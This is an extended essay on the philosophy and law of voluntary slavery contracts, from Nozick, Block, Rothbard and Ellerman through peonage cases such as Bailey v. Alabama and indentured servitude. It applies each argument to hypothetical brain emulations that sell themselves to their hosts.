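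The benefactor reply works fairly well against a complaint about price. The father already exists and has a life to compare with the offer, and a million dollars may be more than he would ever earn. The trouble is that the rich man insisted on the power to kill the father, when he could have saved the child in exchange for ten years of ordinary work or a share of the father's income. Block can answer that this buyer would not have paid for anything less, and if so, the child dies because of the ban. But if slavery contracts were void, some buyers would settle for milder terms, and their sellers would be better off. Whether more buyers would settle or walk away is an empirical question that can't be answered with a few invented examples.

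### Consent to unlimited power

An ordinary seller knows roughly what she is giving up, but someone who agrees to obey any order does not know what the orders will be. Montesquieu and the English jurist William Blackstone thought self-sale was impossible because everything a slave has belongs to the master. The master would get the money back as soon as he paid it, so the slave would have sold himself for nothing.

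Block replies that the slave could give the money to the child's doctor before the master can demand it, or the contract could forbid the master to ask for it. At worst, he says, the sale would be foolish, like working for a dollar a year. Philmore replies that the slave could keep his property and political rights, as employees do, and that the critics were attacking only an extreme form of slavery in which the master may kill the slave.

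These replies deal with the price, but they help only by limiting the owner's power. Frederick would limit it much further. He thinks some people may be "natural slaves", whose most fulfilling life would be one of servitude. One type is too anxious to bear making decisions, and another wants to serve but knows he would quit whenever it got hard. Such people can only find out whether servitude suits them by trying it. But they may be wrong, or may change as they get older, and a lifelong contract would leave them unable to correct the mistake. Frederick would therefore enforce only fixed terms of up to about five years. He would also ban killing the slave, because otherwise, he says, the contracts would attract serial killers looking for a licence.

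Frederick's position is more plausible than Block's because Frederick takes seriously the chance that the seller has misjudged life as a slave. But it still allows an owner to use force for years against someone who has discovered that they hate that life. Frederick accepts this as necessary for a real test, since a slave who could leave whenever he liked would only be pretending.

### Costs to everyone else

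Slavery contracts also affect people who never signed them. An owner might order a slave to hurt a stranger. Block replies that nobody can sell a right they do not have. The slave never had a right to attack the stranger, so the owner cannot have bought one, and the slave may refuse. This is a good reply, though it means the slave has to keep judging for himself which orders to obey.

Joel Feinberg's worry that the public would have to hunt down runaways is harder to answer. Frederick suggests charging the cost of enforcement to the people who make the contracts. He adds that onlookers' distress is not enough to justify a ban, since some people are also distressed by affection between people of different races. A fee would cover police wages, but Feinberg objected to making the public take part at all. People who never sold themselves would also be in danger, because kidnappers could forge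 contracts or beat their victims into signing them.

Nozick considers a related worry, that people in a system which permits anything consensual might fear what they themselves would agree to. He says they can protect themselves by making binding contracts in advance, and that nobody else should lose a freedom because of "a person's fear of himself". Such contracts help people with foresight, but they do little for a father whose child falls ill before he has thought of making one. If he had already bound himself never to sell himself, he would be unable to do so to save the child.

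### Applying the permission to an emulation

If an emulation is a person, Nozick's rule about consent applies to it unchanged. It can permit others to do things to it, and stopping it for its own good would be as paternalistic as stopping a human. Under his test of voluntariness, an emulation that has to work to pay for its hardware is in the same position as a human who has to work to eat.

Philmore's argument from security becomes stronger when applied to emulations. A penniless human might survive on charity or by growing food, but an emulation that cannot pay for hardware stops running. A lifetime guarantee of computing time could therefore be very valuable to it.

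Self-ownership is less straightforward for emulations, because an emulation may run on a machine that belongs to its host, whereas nobody else owns a human adult's body. Nozick's theory still gives the emulation some protection. He says that owning a knife does not include the right to put it between someone's ribs, and by the same reasoning owning a server does not include the right to torture the person running on it. He also denies that making people gives their makers unlimited rights over them. Once a person exists, he has claims "even against those whose purpose in creating him was to violate those claims". But these limits don't settle whether a host must keep supplying electricity to someone who cannot pay. If the host has the right to switch the emulation off, then by Nozick's test an emulation that sells itself to avoid being switched off does so voluntarily, which seems a good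 reason to doubt the test.

Nozick assumes that sellers choose only for themselves, which is the part of his view that fits emulations worst. In Block's example, a father gives up his own freedom to save his child. An emulated father could sell a copy of himself and go home to the child, but Mill's objection to "acting for another" would then apply. Even if he sold himself, the buyer might make thousands of copies of him, and each would be a new person. Nozick expected the next generation to start out free whatever their parents had signed, but if the contract covered every copy, none of them would start out free. Without a separate argument that a copy inherits the original's obligations, Nozick's reasoning permits at most the sale of the one emulation who signed.

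## Can anyone transfer control of their will?

Nozick would permit people to sell themselves, but this only matters if they can transfer rights over themselves, which he never showed. Several writers who share his respect for property and contract think people cannot. A woman who has sold herself still has to decide whether to obey each of the buyer's orders. These writers argue that if her will stays with her, the buyer has not received what he paid for.

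### Promises and property

Murray Rothbard, an economist who helped found the modern libertarian movement, thought courts should enforce a contract only when breaking it amounts to theft. He explains this "title-transfer" theory in *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, a chapter reprinted in Mises Daily. If Smith gives Jones $1,000 now in return for $1,100 next year, and Jones doesn't pay, Jones is keeping money that belongs to Smith. But someone who promises to marry and then backs out has stolen nothing, and nobody thinks a court should force the wedding. Rothbard concludes that a promise alone never justifies force, even if the other party relied on it.

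Rothbard then imagines that Smith agrees to obey the Jones Corporation for the rest of his life. Smith could transfer his shoes or his house to the company, but not his control over his own mind and body. Smith has therefore only made a promise, and he may leave whenever he likes without paying for the years of service the company expected. But if the company paid him $1,000,000 in advance, he must return it with interest, because the payment was conditional on his service. Rothbard applies the same reasoning to volunteer soldiers who desert.

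Rothbard would also enforce a performance bond, in which a person agrees to pay a fixed sum if they fail to do something. He sets no upper limit on the sum, so a buyer could demand a bond of a billion dollars. Smith would be free to leave, but he would then owe more than he could ever earn. Kinsella's version of the theory, in *A Libertarian Theory of Contract* (2003), would limit this debt. He argues that nobody can transfer title to something that doesn't exist, so an agreement to pay later covers only money the person has when the payment falls due.

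### Can control pass to someone else?

The legal scholar Randy Barnett argues that a person cannot transfer a right to control something if they cannot transfer the control itself. Suppose Ann agrees to transfer control of her body to Ben. She can follow his orders, but she still moves her own arms, and Ben has to rely on her to do it. She has therefore agreed to a transfer she cannot make. Barnett calls control like Ben's metaphorical, in a passage quoted in *Problem dobrowolnego niewolnictwa w filozofii politycznej libertarianizmu* (Dominiak 2017), a Polish article on voluntary slavery.

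Block replies that the will is irrelevant because the contract concerns the body. The master buys a right to use force if the slave disobeys, and he can exercise that right whatever the slave is thinking. Prisoners also keep their wills, yet most people think the state may lock them up. Dominiak adds that a borrower who no longer wants to repay a loan still owes the money, and that people own animals even though an animal directly controls its own movements.

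Block's reply defeats the simplest version of the argument, because keeping your will doesn't prove that nobody may use force against you. But because Ann keeps her will, the buyer gets less than he may have hoped for. He is allowed to punish her when she refuses, but she still decides whether to obey.

The example of the prisoner comes from Kinsella, who opposes slavery contracts for a different reason. A farmer who acquires an unowned ox can later abandon it or give it away because he came to own it by taking possession of it, but nobody acquires their own body this way. Kinsella argues that people have the best claim to their bodies because they control them directly, whereas anyone else has to act through a body of their own. A person can lose this claim by attacking someone, since the victim may then use force in return, but not by signing a contract, which isn't an attack. This explains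 why prisons might be acceptable when slavery contracts are not, but Block can still ask why consent, which makes surgery permissible, could not also make later force permissible.

Long (1994), in *Slavery Contracts and Inalienable Rights*, focuses on the buyer instead of the seller. He thinks that living a fully human life means dealing with others by persuasion and using violence only against aggressors. In his view, the buyer's duty not to coerce the seller comes from this fact about the buyer, so the seller cannot release him from it by signing a contract. Someone who sells herself is therefore selling something that was never hers. Like Rothbard, Long would make her return the price if she left, but he would also make her pay damages.

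Long has to explain why a surgeon doesn't violate the same duty. He could say that operating on a willing patient isn't coercion, but Block says the same about whipping a slave who agreed to it years ago. They disagree about whether the earlier agreement still counts once the slave objects, which was also the difficulty with Mill's slave who changes his mind.

### Four kinds of rights

Dominiak analyses the contract with a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld published in the 1910s. Hohfeld noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations between people. Each has a counterpart held by the other person.

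| One person has | The other has | In a self-sale |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | Before the sale, the buyer must not hit or confine the seller |
| A liberty | No claim | After the sale, the buyer may do so, and the seller has no claim against it |
| A power | A liability | By signing, the seller changes what the buyer may do |
| An immunity | A disability | The seller can no longer change it back |

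A patient who consents to surgery gives the surgeon a liberty to operate but no immunity, because the patient can still withdraw consent. The buyer in Block's slavery contract needs both, so Block must show that people can give up the power to withdraw consent.

The scheme also reveals a problem with one of Barnett's arguments. In passages Block quotes from *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (1986), Barnett says that a seller who can still resist must keep a right to resist, and that this contradicts the buyer's right to use force. If both rights are liberties, they don't contradict each other, just as two boxers are each at liberty to throw a punch and to block one. They conflict only if the seller also has a duty not to resist or run away, as Block thinks she does.

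Dominiak goes further and argues that no right at all can be inalienable. He adapts a proof by the philosopher Hillel Steiner:

1. If Ann's right over herself is inalienable, she is not at liberty to give it up, so she has a duty to keep it.
2. Every duty is owed to someone else. Suppose that Ann owes this one to Ben, who then has a claim that she keep her right.
3. If Ben can waive his claim, Ann can give up her right after all.
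4. If Ben cannot waive it, he has a duty to keep it, which he owes to a third person. The same question then arises about that person, and so on without end.

The proof goes wrong at the first step, because being unable to do something in law is different from having a duty not to do it. A ten-year-old who signs a mortgage hasn't broken a duty to anybody, even though her signature has no legal effect. Dominiak infers the duty from the inability by treating a legal power as a kind of liberty. He also considers a ruler who bans the transfer, and replies that the ruler could always lift the ban. But people still couldn't make the transfer until the ruler did so, just as a child can't take out a mortgage today even though a parliament could change the law to allow it.

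### The hired criminal

Ellerman makes a stronger argument, based on responsibility, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*. Someone who rents a shovel from its owner decides where to dig and is responsible for the hole. A man who rents himself out on the same terms can dig where he is told, but he shares responsibility for what he does. If he helps bury a murder victim, he cannot defend himself in court by saying he was only a tool.

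A slavery contract gives the seller the legal role of a thing. Ellerman argues that nobody can fulfil such a contract, because no act of obedience can turn a person into a thing. The law can only treat the slave's obedience as if it were fulfilment. He concludes that these contracts are void even if the seller's consent is free and well informed. Similarly, if a man agrees to live as his neighbour's dog in return for food and care, and the neighbour later has him put down, the neighbour has committed murder despite the agreement. Ellerman cites a report that Nozick himself accepted in later life that some rights should be inalienable.

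American courts had trouble keeping up the pretence. Ellerman quotes an Alabama court that, before the Civil War, treated slaves as persons when they committed crimes but held that in civil matters, such as making contracts, "they are things, not persons". Block's comparison with prisoners doesn't answer this point, because a prisoner is still a person in law.

Block also replies that a gangster could buy a hit man's responsibility by agreeing to suffer the penalty for him. But he admits that if the gangster runs away, the hit man must suffer it himself, which suggests that the gangster was only providing insurance. His other, better reply follows from his view that a slave may refuse an order to hurt a stranger. If the slave obeys, he stays liable for the crime. Dominiak adds that a slave whose master forces him to hurt someone owes the victim compensation and can recover it from the master.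 If they act together willingly, each is liable.

This removes the conflict over crimes, but Ellerman can say that the slave is just as responsible when he harvests wheat. The argument then depends on what else the contract takes away. If the slave cannot own anything, sue or make agreements, the law treats a capable adult as though he were not one. If he keeps all these abilities and owes only a lifetime of obedience, it is much less clear that the law treats him as a thing. Mill's worry that the slave cannot leave is a better objection to that milder contract.

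Ellerman compares self-sale with coverture, the old form of marriage in which a wife's separate legal existence was suspended. She could own property and make contracts only in her husband's name. The law had considered her competent to manage her own affairs before she married, and marriage did not make her less competent. Democratic countries abolished coverture in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, even though many brides had consented to it.

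Ellerman thinks coverture was wrong for reasons beyond its unfairness to women. He imagines a version open to both sexes, in which any adult could become the legal dependant of another. He thinks this would be invalid too, because the dependant would still be a competent adult. The example is persuasive, though it doesn't rule out other explanations. Someone could also object to the new contract because it would be hard to leave, or because richer people would usually end up as the guardians.

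Ellerman accepts that, if his argument is right, ordinary employment is wrong too. A baker cannot hand over her actions for eight hours any more than for a lifetime. She and her employer make the bread together, yet the employer alone owns the loaves and owes money for the flour. Ellerman would replace employment with firms that belong to the people who work in them.

Most people will suspect that this argument contains a mistake, most likely in the step from responsibility to ownership. The baker can be fully responsible for making a loaf and still have agreed that it will belong to the bakery. The law can uphold that agreement without treating her as equipment. She keeps her wages, can sue her employer and can quit. Ellerman also objects that managers govern in the owner's name and not on behalf of the staff. That may be a good reason to want more democracy at work, but it doesn't show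 that employees have the legal status of things. His argument against slavery can therefore succeed even if his argument against employment fails.

### When the buyer can edit the seller

None of these works discusses emulations, so applying their arguments to emulations is an extrapolation, but they do mention a few similar cases. Block says that a person can lose his will through a lobotomy, and perhaps one day through a "zombie" pill, and notes that Barnett makes a similar concession about drugs, brainwashing and psychosurgery. Ellerman imagines a computer in someone's brain that lets a customer take over the person's body by flipping a switch, and accepts that this would be a real case of one person employing another as an instrument. Francis Hutcheson, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher whose theory of inalienable rights Ellerman revives, thought nobody could really change their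 "sentiments, judgments, and inward affections, at the pleasure of another", but an emulation's host might be able to make such changes to it within hours.

Suppose an emulated accountant named Tomas sells himself to the company that hosts him. Block's distinction between the body and the will is hard to apply here, because Tomas has no body apart from the company's hardware. Dominiak argues that people can own only physical things, since the same thought or text can exist in many places at once. On that view, Tomas has nothing to sell, and the company needs no contract because it already owns the hardware. This conclusion seems absurd if Tomas is a person, and it suggests that his rights over himself are not property rights in a physical object.

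The company might edit Tomas to love bookkeeping and feel loyal to the firm while leaving his judgement intact. He would still notice a forged invoice and decide whether to report it. The company would have changed his desires but would still rely on him to act, just as Ben relied on Ann. Ellerman's argument therefore applies in full, and it would still be false to call Tomas a thing. If he commits fraud on the company's orders, he shares responsibility for it, though perhaps less of it if the edit weakened his scruples.

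Rothbard's argument protects this Tomas less. It allows him to leave if he changes his mind, but the company has made sure that he won't. His contentment doesn't show that he is free, and whether it counts as consent is a separate question. Block himself describes a kidnapped man who shovels coal in a dungeon until his spirit breaks and he stops objecting, and says the man is still a kidnap victim.

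The company could also get Tomas's agreement without editing him, by restoring him after each refusal until one run agreed. Every run would make its own decision, so Barnett would be right that Tomas's will had not passed to anyone. But the company would choose which of his decisions took effect, and an argument about the will alone does not cover this kind of control.

A more drastic edit might leave no person at all. The company could delete Tomas's judgement, memories and feelings and keep only his skill with spreadsheets. Dominiak points out that surgery can remove a will without transferring it to anyone, and so could this edit. The company would own a useful program but not Tomas. Any wrong would lie in destroying him, which is most like killing someone who has agreed to die. However, a mind that can no longer make decisions may still feel pain. The company would have an incentive to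 claim that nobody was left, since it would then have no duties to Tomas, so it should have to prove this.

The hardest case for all these writers is one in which the company gains control and Tomas survives. Its software might move his virtual hands while he watches, or while his own deliberation is switched off. Tomas would not be responsible for what the hands did. The company could have everything Tomas promised in the contract, so the objection that nobody can fulfil such a contract would fail. Kinsella's argument would weaken too, because the company would have the direct control that gave Tomas the best claim to himself. Tomas had that control first, but he agreed to give it up.

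It doesn't follow that the company may own Tomas. Dominiak points out that if ownership depended on direct control, paralysed people might be the only people others could enslave. Babies aren't responsible for their actions either, and nobody may own them. Block says people have the same rights asleep as awake. These examples suggest Ellerman's test is too narrow, since someone can have the moral standing of a person without being responsible for anything at the time. Long's argument works better here because it depends on the buyer's duty not to coerce, which remains when the seller loses the ability to resist. But Long would still have to explain why Tomas's agreement doesn't make the takeover voluntary. If the company switched its software off, Tomas could decide and object again, and Ellerman's original argument would again apply to him.

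## Why do courts refuse to enforce contracts to serve?

Some courts used to uphold self-sale without asking whether anyone can hand over their will. Roman judges upheld it when the adult being sold had taken a share of the price, and courts in several southern American states upheld it just before the Civil War. English and American courts today will not order a person to finish even a week's work.

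### Legal systems that allowed self-sale

Roman law officially forbade free people to sell themselves. Rio (2012), in *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100*, explains that Roman jurists treated self-sale as a kind of fraud. A free man might pose as a slave, have an accomplice sell him, take part of the money and then claim his freedom. He could win if he had been under twenty, if he had not known he was free, or if the buyer had also known he was free. In practice, courts looked at whether he had shared in the price. Slaves never received part of their own price, so taking a share proved he had known he was free.

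The penalty for this fraud was to remain a slave, so the buyer kept what he had paid for. Ellerman quotes a passage from Justinian's *Institutes* that lists sharing in the price of one's own sale, alongside birth and capture, as a way of becoming a slave. The relatives of a man who sold himself could sue for his freedom against his wishes. Emperors also annulled some private self-sales, but Rio thinks they mainly wanted to control changes of status, which affected who owed tax. In the late ninth century, the Byzantine emperor Leo VI ordered both parties flogged and left the seller free. Rio knows of no other emperor who seriously tried to stop the practice.

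Between 1856 and the Civil War, seven southern states, starting with Virginia, passed laws that let free Black people enslave themselves (West, 2020, *Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests*). Under *An ACT providing for the voluntary enslavement of the free negroes* (Virginia General Assembly, 1856), a woman of eighteen or a man of twenty-one could petition a court and name a master. The clerk posted a notice on the courthouse door for a month. The court then questioned the petitioner and the proposed master separately, with the state's attorney present, to rule out fraud. If the court approved, the master paid the state treasury half of what the petitioner would be worth as a slave, and the petitioner got nothing. From then on, the petitioner had the same status as someone born into slavery. *An ACT for the Voluntary Enslavement of Free Negroes* (Virginia General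 Assembly, 1861) removed the master's payment.

A separate interview might catch a master who had bullied someone into signing, but much of the pressure came from the states. As the Library of Virginia explains, an 1806 law allowed the government to sell freed people who stayed in Virginia more than a year after emancipation. Arkansas ordered every free Black person to leave by 1860 or choose a master. Even so, West found only 143 petitions across the South, which had about a quarter of a million free Black residents. Most petitioners wanted to stay with their families. Walker Fitch, a young labourer in Virginia, asked in 1861 to belong to the man who owned his wife and children. His petition, which is in that man's handwriting, describes Fitch as weary of freedom.

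### Damages instead of work

When an employee quits before their contract ends, an English or American court may order them to compensate the employer but will not normally order them back to work. If a chef leaves three months early and her replacement costs £1,000 a month more, she might owe £3,000. An order to do what was promised is called specific performance, and courts sometimes grant it for a sale of land because no other plot is quite the same.

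The Indiana Supreme Court's *Case of Clark* (1821) explains why contracts to work are different from other contracts. Mary Clark, a Black woman, had come to Indiana with a man who had bought her as a slave in Kentucky. He freed her in exchange for a long indenture, which he cancelled in October 1816. That day, she bound herself to G. W. Johnston as a housemaid for twenty years. She later asked a court to release her. Indiana's constitution banned involuntary servitude, so the court had to decide whether her signature made her service voluntary.

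Judge Holman pointed out that if a court enforced a servant's contract, she, unlike someone selling land, would have to spend years taking orders from the person who had just defeated her in court. He thought this would be as degrading as slavery. He also thought that her signature could not prove she was still willing to serve. A court could presume she was willing while she worked without complaint, but not once she asked to leave. Mill later argued similarly that staying in a job is evidence of willingness only if one is free to leave. Holman made an exception for apprentices, because they were children and the master exercised a parent's authority.

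Courts may still stop someone from working for a rival. The soprano Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing for three months at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, and nowhere else without his permission. Then Covent Garden offered her more money. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), Lord St Leonards accepted that he could not make her sing for Lumley, but he forbade her to sing for anyone else. He admitted that the ban might lead her to keep her promise.

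An order not to work for anyone else can come close to forcing someone to work for their old employer. English judges have therefore been reluctant to grant one if it would leave the worker to choose between that employer and destitution. When Warner Brothers asked an English court in 1936 to stop Bette Davis from acting for other studios, the judge agreed partly because she could earn a living in some other way, though few film stars would want to.

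Refusing to enforce service contracts also makes it harder for workers to borrow. The economist Frank Knight, whom Ellerman quotes, complained that people cannot raise money on their future labour because no court will enforce a contract to deliver it. A farmer who needs money for training can mortgage a field but not ten years of his own work. An ordinary loan partly solves this problem, because the borrower can repay it from any job. But lenders will charge more, or refuse, if they think the borrower might never earn enough.

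### When quitting is a crime

The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States, except as a punishment for crime. It applies to private people as well as governments. Congress passed the Peonage Act in 1867. Peonage is forcing someone to work to pay off a debt, and it was an established system in New Mexico. The Act cancels any state law that enforces the "voluntary or involuntary" labour of peons. The Act also makes it a crime to hold anyone in peonage, to arrest them for that purpose or to return them to it.

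The word "voluntary" matters because many peons had agreed to work for their creditors. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such an agreement affects only how the peonage begins. A debtor who cannot quit until he has paid is in involuntary servitude, even if he signed willingly, but he is a free worker if he can quit and face a claim for damages.

Samuel Clyatt travelled from Georgia to Florida, where he had two Black men, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, arrested for larceny. He took them back to Georgia by force to work off a debt. The Court upheld the Peonage Act but overturned his conviction because he was charged with returning the men to peonage, and prosecutors had not shown that they had been peons before.

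Alabama pressured workers less obviously, through its fraud law. The law made it a crime to take an advance on wages intending to cheat the employer. From 1903 a jury could infer this intention merely because a worker had quit without good reason and had not repaid the money. The state's rules of evidence also barred the worker from testifying about his intention. In December 1907 a Black labourer named Bailey took a $15 advance and agreed to work for a year at $12 a month. His employer would keep back $1.25 a month, enough to clear the debt over the year. Bailey left after about five weeks. A jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to pay a $30 fine and costs or do 136 days of hard labour.

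The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this part of the law in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Alabama clearly could not have let the company lock Bailey up until he had worked off the $15, or sent constables to bring him back. Justice Hughes argued that the threat of prison has the same effect, since a worker who expects to go to prison for leaving will stay without a guard. Hughes thought Bailey's contract made no difference, because otherwise employers could get around the ban on forced labour with a small advance and a signature.

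Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed. He thought a state could make breach of contract a crime, and that the prospect of prison gave workers one more reason to keep a fair bargain. He wrote that the state should prohibit a contract that ought not to be made. Holmes had a point, since courts allow damages, which also put pressure on workers. But a worker who owes $15 can take a better job and repay the money from his wages. Bailey had to work under compulsion, either for the company or in prison.

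Another Alabama law let an employer pay a convict's fine and have him work it off. If the convict stopped working, he committed a new offence and received a new fine, which another employer could pay on the same terms. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was peonage.

Florida kept re-enacting a law like the one used against Bailey. In 1943 the state used it to arrest an illiterate Black labourer named Pollock, who had taken a $5 advance and not worked it off. He had no lawyer and thought that quitting while in debt was itself a crime, so he pleaded guilty. The judge fined him $100, with sixty days in jail if he did not pay. Florida argued that his plea made the presumption of fraud irrelevant. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), because the presumption had probably helped persuade him to plead guilty.

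Removing the presumption from such laws did not always protect workers. Maine's similar law for lumber workers had no such presumption, but a federal commission reported in 1910 that the state's rural magistrates convicted men for leaving in debt without considering whether they had meant to cheat anyone. Foremen used the threat of arrest to keep men working in remote forest camps, which some had walked sixty or seventy miles to reach.

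Justice Jackson wrote in *Pollock* that workers defend themselves against low pay and bad treatment mainly by changing employers. If they cannot leave, their employer has little reason to treat them better, and conditions also get worse for the free workers who compete with them. This gives courts a reason to refuse enforcement even when a particular worker would be happy to be bound, because the contract also harms competitors who never agreed to it. That harm would be serious only if such contracts became common.

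States may still punish real fraud, such as taking advances from several employers for the same month's work. The law is less clear in other cases. Pope (2010), in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor*, notes that the Supreme Court had not adopted a general standard for labour claims under the ban on involuntary servitude, and suggests that *Pollock* contains one.

### Sailors and soldiers

In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), before the peonage cases, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the authorities to force sailors to work. Four men joined the *Arago* in San Francisco for a voyage to Chile and beyond, but they disliked the job and left the ship at Astoria, Oregon. A magistrate jailed them for about sixteen days until the ship was ready to sail, and a marshal put them back on board. They still refused to work and were arrested again when the ship reached San Francisco.

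Justice Brown, writing for the majority, argued that servitude is not involuntary if people enter it knowingly and willingly, even if they want to leave later. This is hard to reconcile with *Clyatt* and *Bailey*. He also argued more narrowly that sailors' contracts had been an exception since ancient times because a crew that deserts can endanger the ship. This would justify stopping a sailor from leaving in a storm, but it is a much weaker reason for forcing him back from an Oregon harbour, where the captain could look for a replacement.

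Brown added that sailors lacked the full responsibility of ordinary adults and needed protection, as children do. This is an odd reason to hold them to a contract, because when people cannot judge a bargain, courts usually protect them by letting them out of it.

Justice Harlan, dissenting, compared the men's arrest to the seizure of runaway slaves. He quoted a Massachusetts case about a woman who had agreed to serve a man for five years, doing whatever work he chose, wherever he chose, and for anyone he transferred the contract to. The judges refused to enforce it, reasoning that if she could sell five years in this way, she could sell ten, or her whole life. Philmore used the same reasoning to defend selling oneself for life. The Massachusetts judges could reject his conclusion without condemning ordinary jobs, because they objected to the master's unlimited choice of work as well as the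 length of the term.

Thayer's *Fugitive Slave / Fugitive Sailor* (2024) describes the *Arago* decision as a low point for post-Civil War ideas about free labour. Congress ended forced service on American merchant ships with the Seamen's Act of 1915, according to the history column Offbeat Oregon. But the Supreme Court has kept the principle that the Thirteenth Amendment allows some traditional exceptions, and mentioned it with approval in 1988.

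Soldiers are still an exception. A volunteer who deserts can face a court martial, even though he joined by signing an agreement. The usual justification is national defence, which does little to support self-sale, because a soldier owes his service to the state and a private buyer does not need to maintain an army.

### International rules

The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as one person exercising powers of ownership over another, so a contract does not change whether someone is enslaved. When states later drafted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, some wanted it to ban only "involuntary" servitude. Others objected that nobody should be able to contract themselves into bondage, and the final text bans servitude without that qualification.

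The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 covers work demanded of people under threat of a penalty when they have not offered to do it voluntarily, with exceptions for compulsory military service, some prison labour and emergencies. The International Labour Organization's expert committee holds that workers keep the right to leave a job even if they freely accepted it. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Chowdury v. Greece* (2017). Strawberry pickers from Bangladesh had accepted their jobs willingly, but their employer then withheld their wages, and they stayed partly because leaving would have meant giving up the money. The court held that this was forced labour despite their earlier consent.

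A 1956 United Nations convention covers debtors who pledge their own labour, or that of someone they control, as security for a debt. It defines the arrangement as debt bondage if the fair value of the work does not go towards the debt, or if its length and nature have no set limits. An emulation that agreed to do any task until it had paid for its hardware could easily meet this definition. An original who pledged a copy's labour might also be responsible for debt bondage.

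### Would these rules protect an emulation?

No court has decided whether an emulation would count as a person under these laws. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery without saying whom it protects, but in 2012 a federal court in California held that it applies only to persons, and so dismissed a claim that SeaWorld was enslaving five orcas. An emulation would have a better case than an orca because it could tell the court that it remembered being human. Since that ruling, Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, but it is unclear whether they would cover an emulation of a human brain.

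A buyer cannot enforce an emulation's contract to sell itself, whether or not the emulation is a person. The contract is void if the emulation is a person, and an emulation that is not a person could not have made a contract. But the buyer may not mind losing the contract if the court treats the emulation as software he already owns.

Suppose a court does recognise emulations as persons. An emulated bookkeeper who quits after a month may own only the money for next week's computing time. If she can keep it, the buyer can recover almost nothing in damages, but if he can take it, she will stop running. The law usually lets human debtors keep some basic possessions, and an emulation would need similar protection for its computing time. Otherwise, quitting could be much worse for her than the 136 days of hard labour that Bailey faced.

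An order not to work for rivals could have the same effect. Johanna Wagner could wait three months, but an emulation that has to pay for every hour it runs might have to go back to the buyer. A judge who followed the reasoning in Bette Davis's case should refuse the order unless the emulation could support itself with other work.

An exception for emergencies, like the one for sailors in a storm, would be easier to justify. An emulation directing air traffic should not walk off mid-shift. But if another trained controller can take over within minutes, the emergency will be short and does not justify the host holding anyone for years.

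A host may not need a court to make an uploaded mind serve. Mary Clark's master asked the judges only to refuse to help her leave, not to make her work. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered her release, reasoning that if the law will not force someone to serve, it should not let a stronger party do so by "the law of the strong".

An emulation's host would have far more power than Johnston had. The host could enforce a void contract by pausing a worker until she agreed to continue, or by deleting her as a warning to others. As with Mill's remedy, voiding the contract would not free her unless a court ordered her release and someone could make the host obey.

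Clark could bring her case before a judge, but an emulation might have to petition the court over a network that its host controls. The host could pause the emulation before the hearing, or restore it to a state from before it decided to complain. It would then be dangerous to presume, as Holman did, that someone who works without complaint is willing. Even in Indiana, the favourable ruling did not free everyone. Lighty notes in a research summary on Clark's case that censuses continued to record slaves in the state until 1840.

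Criminal law can help a worker who cannot sue, because prosecutors can act without a complaint from her. The Peonage Act originally carried up to five years in prison, and a federal law passed in 2000 also covers people who obtain labour by threatening serious harm, whether or not there is a debt. But prosecutors would still need evidence. Clyatt won his appeal because prosecutors had not proved what happened to Gordon and Ridley before he seized them. If a host deleted a worker who had asked to leave and started an earlier copy that had not yet asked, the only record of the request might be in the host's logs.

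## How did the market in indentured servants work?

American courts now refuse to make people work out their contracts, but courts in the colonies and the early United States upheld a large market in bound labour. Poor Europeans signed fixed-term indentures in exchange for passage across the Atlantic. The economist Farley Grubb (1994), in *The Disappearance of Organized Markets for European Immigrant Servants*, dates the market from about 1620, at Jamestown, to about 1820, when it ended in Philadelphia, Baltimore and New Orleans. Roughly half of the Europeans who emigrated to British North America in the eighteenth century paid for their passage this way. Their contracts are some of the best evidence of what happens when many free people sell their future labour.

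### From London to the colonies

On 3 July 1683, Elizabeth Spence, who was in her early twenties, agreed in London to work in Virginia for four years. She would serve a sailor called William Orton, or anyone to whom he passed the contract. In return, Orton would provide her passage, food, clothes and lodging, and a payment known as freedom dues at the end of the term. *Bound and Filed* (Tycko, 2021) traces what happened to the contract.

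Orton was probably a middleman. The economist David Galenson (1981) describes the market's two stages in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital*. First, a merchant, captain or sailor in England signed up a servant and put them on a ship. Ships that had brought sugar and tobacco to England often had spare room on the way back. When the ship arrived, the merchant or his agent sold the contract to a planter or farmer, who could later resell the rest of the term. Colonial servants, unlike English apprentices, did not have to agree to such transfers.

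People signed because they could not afford the fare to the colonies. It was about £6 in the early seventeenth century, when an unskilled English labourer earned £10 to £15 a year, according to Galenson's *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984). A labourer who earned £12 and saved a tenth of it would have needed five years. An ordinary loan was hard to get because a lender in London could not easily collect from a borrower in Virginia. Neighbours could collect from each other more easily and seldom needed indentures. One exception was Richard Atkinson, a Barbados planter who borrowed 2,000 pounds of cotton in 1640 and agreed that the lender could take him as a servant for six years if he did not repay it on time.

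Germans who sailed to Philadelphia usually travelled on credit instead. These "redemptioners" had about two weeks after landing to find the fare. Those who failed had to sell their labour, but they could meet their buyers before agreeing to a term. Some families cleared their entire debt by selling the time of their teenage children, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Indentured Servitude*.

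While the contract lasted, a servant could not marry, vote or earn other income, as the American Philosophical Society's *Length of Indenture* explains. The master could inflict moderate physical punishment. Servants could go to court over abuse, neglect or being kept past the end of their term, but unlike ordinary debtors, they could not free themselves by repaying a fixed sum. Those who ran away usually had to serve extra time, often several days for each day of absence.

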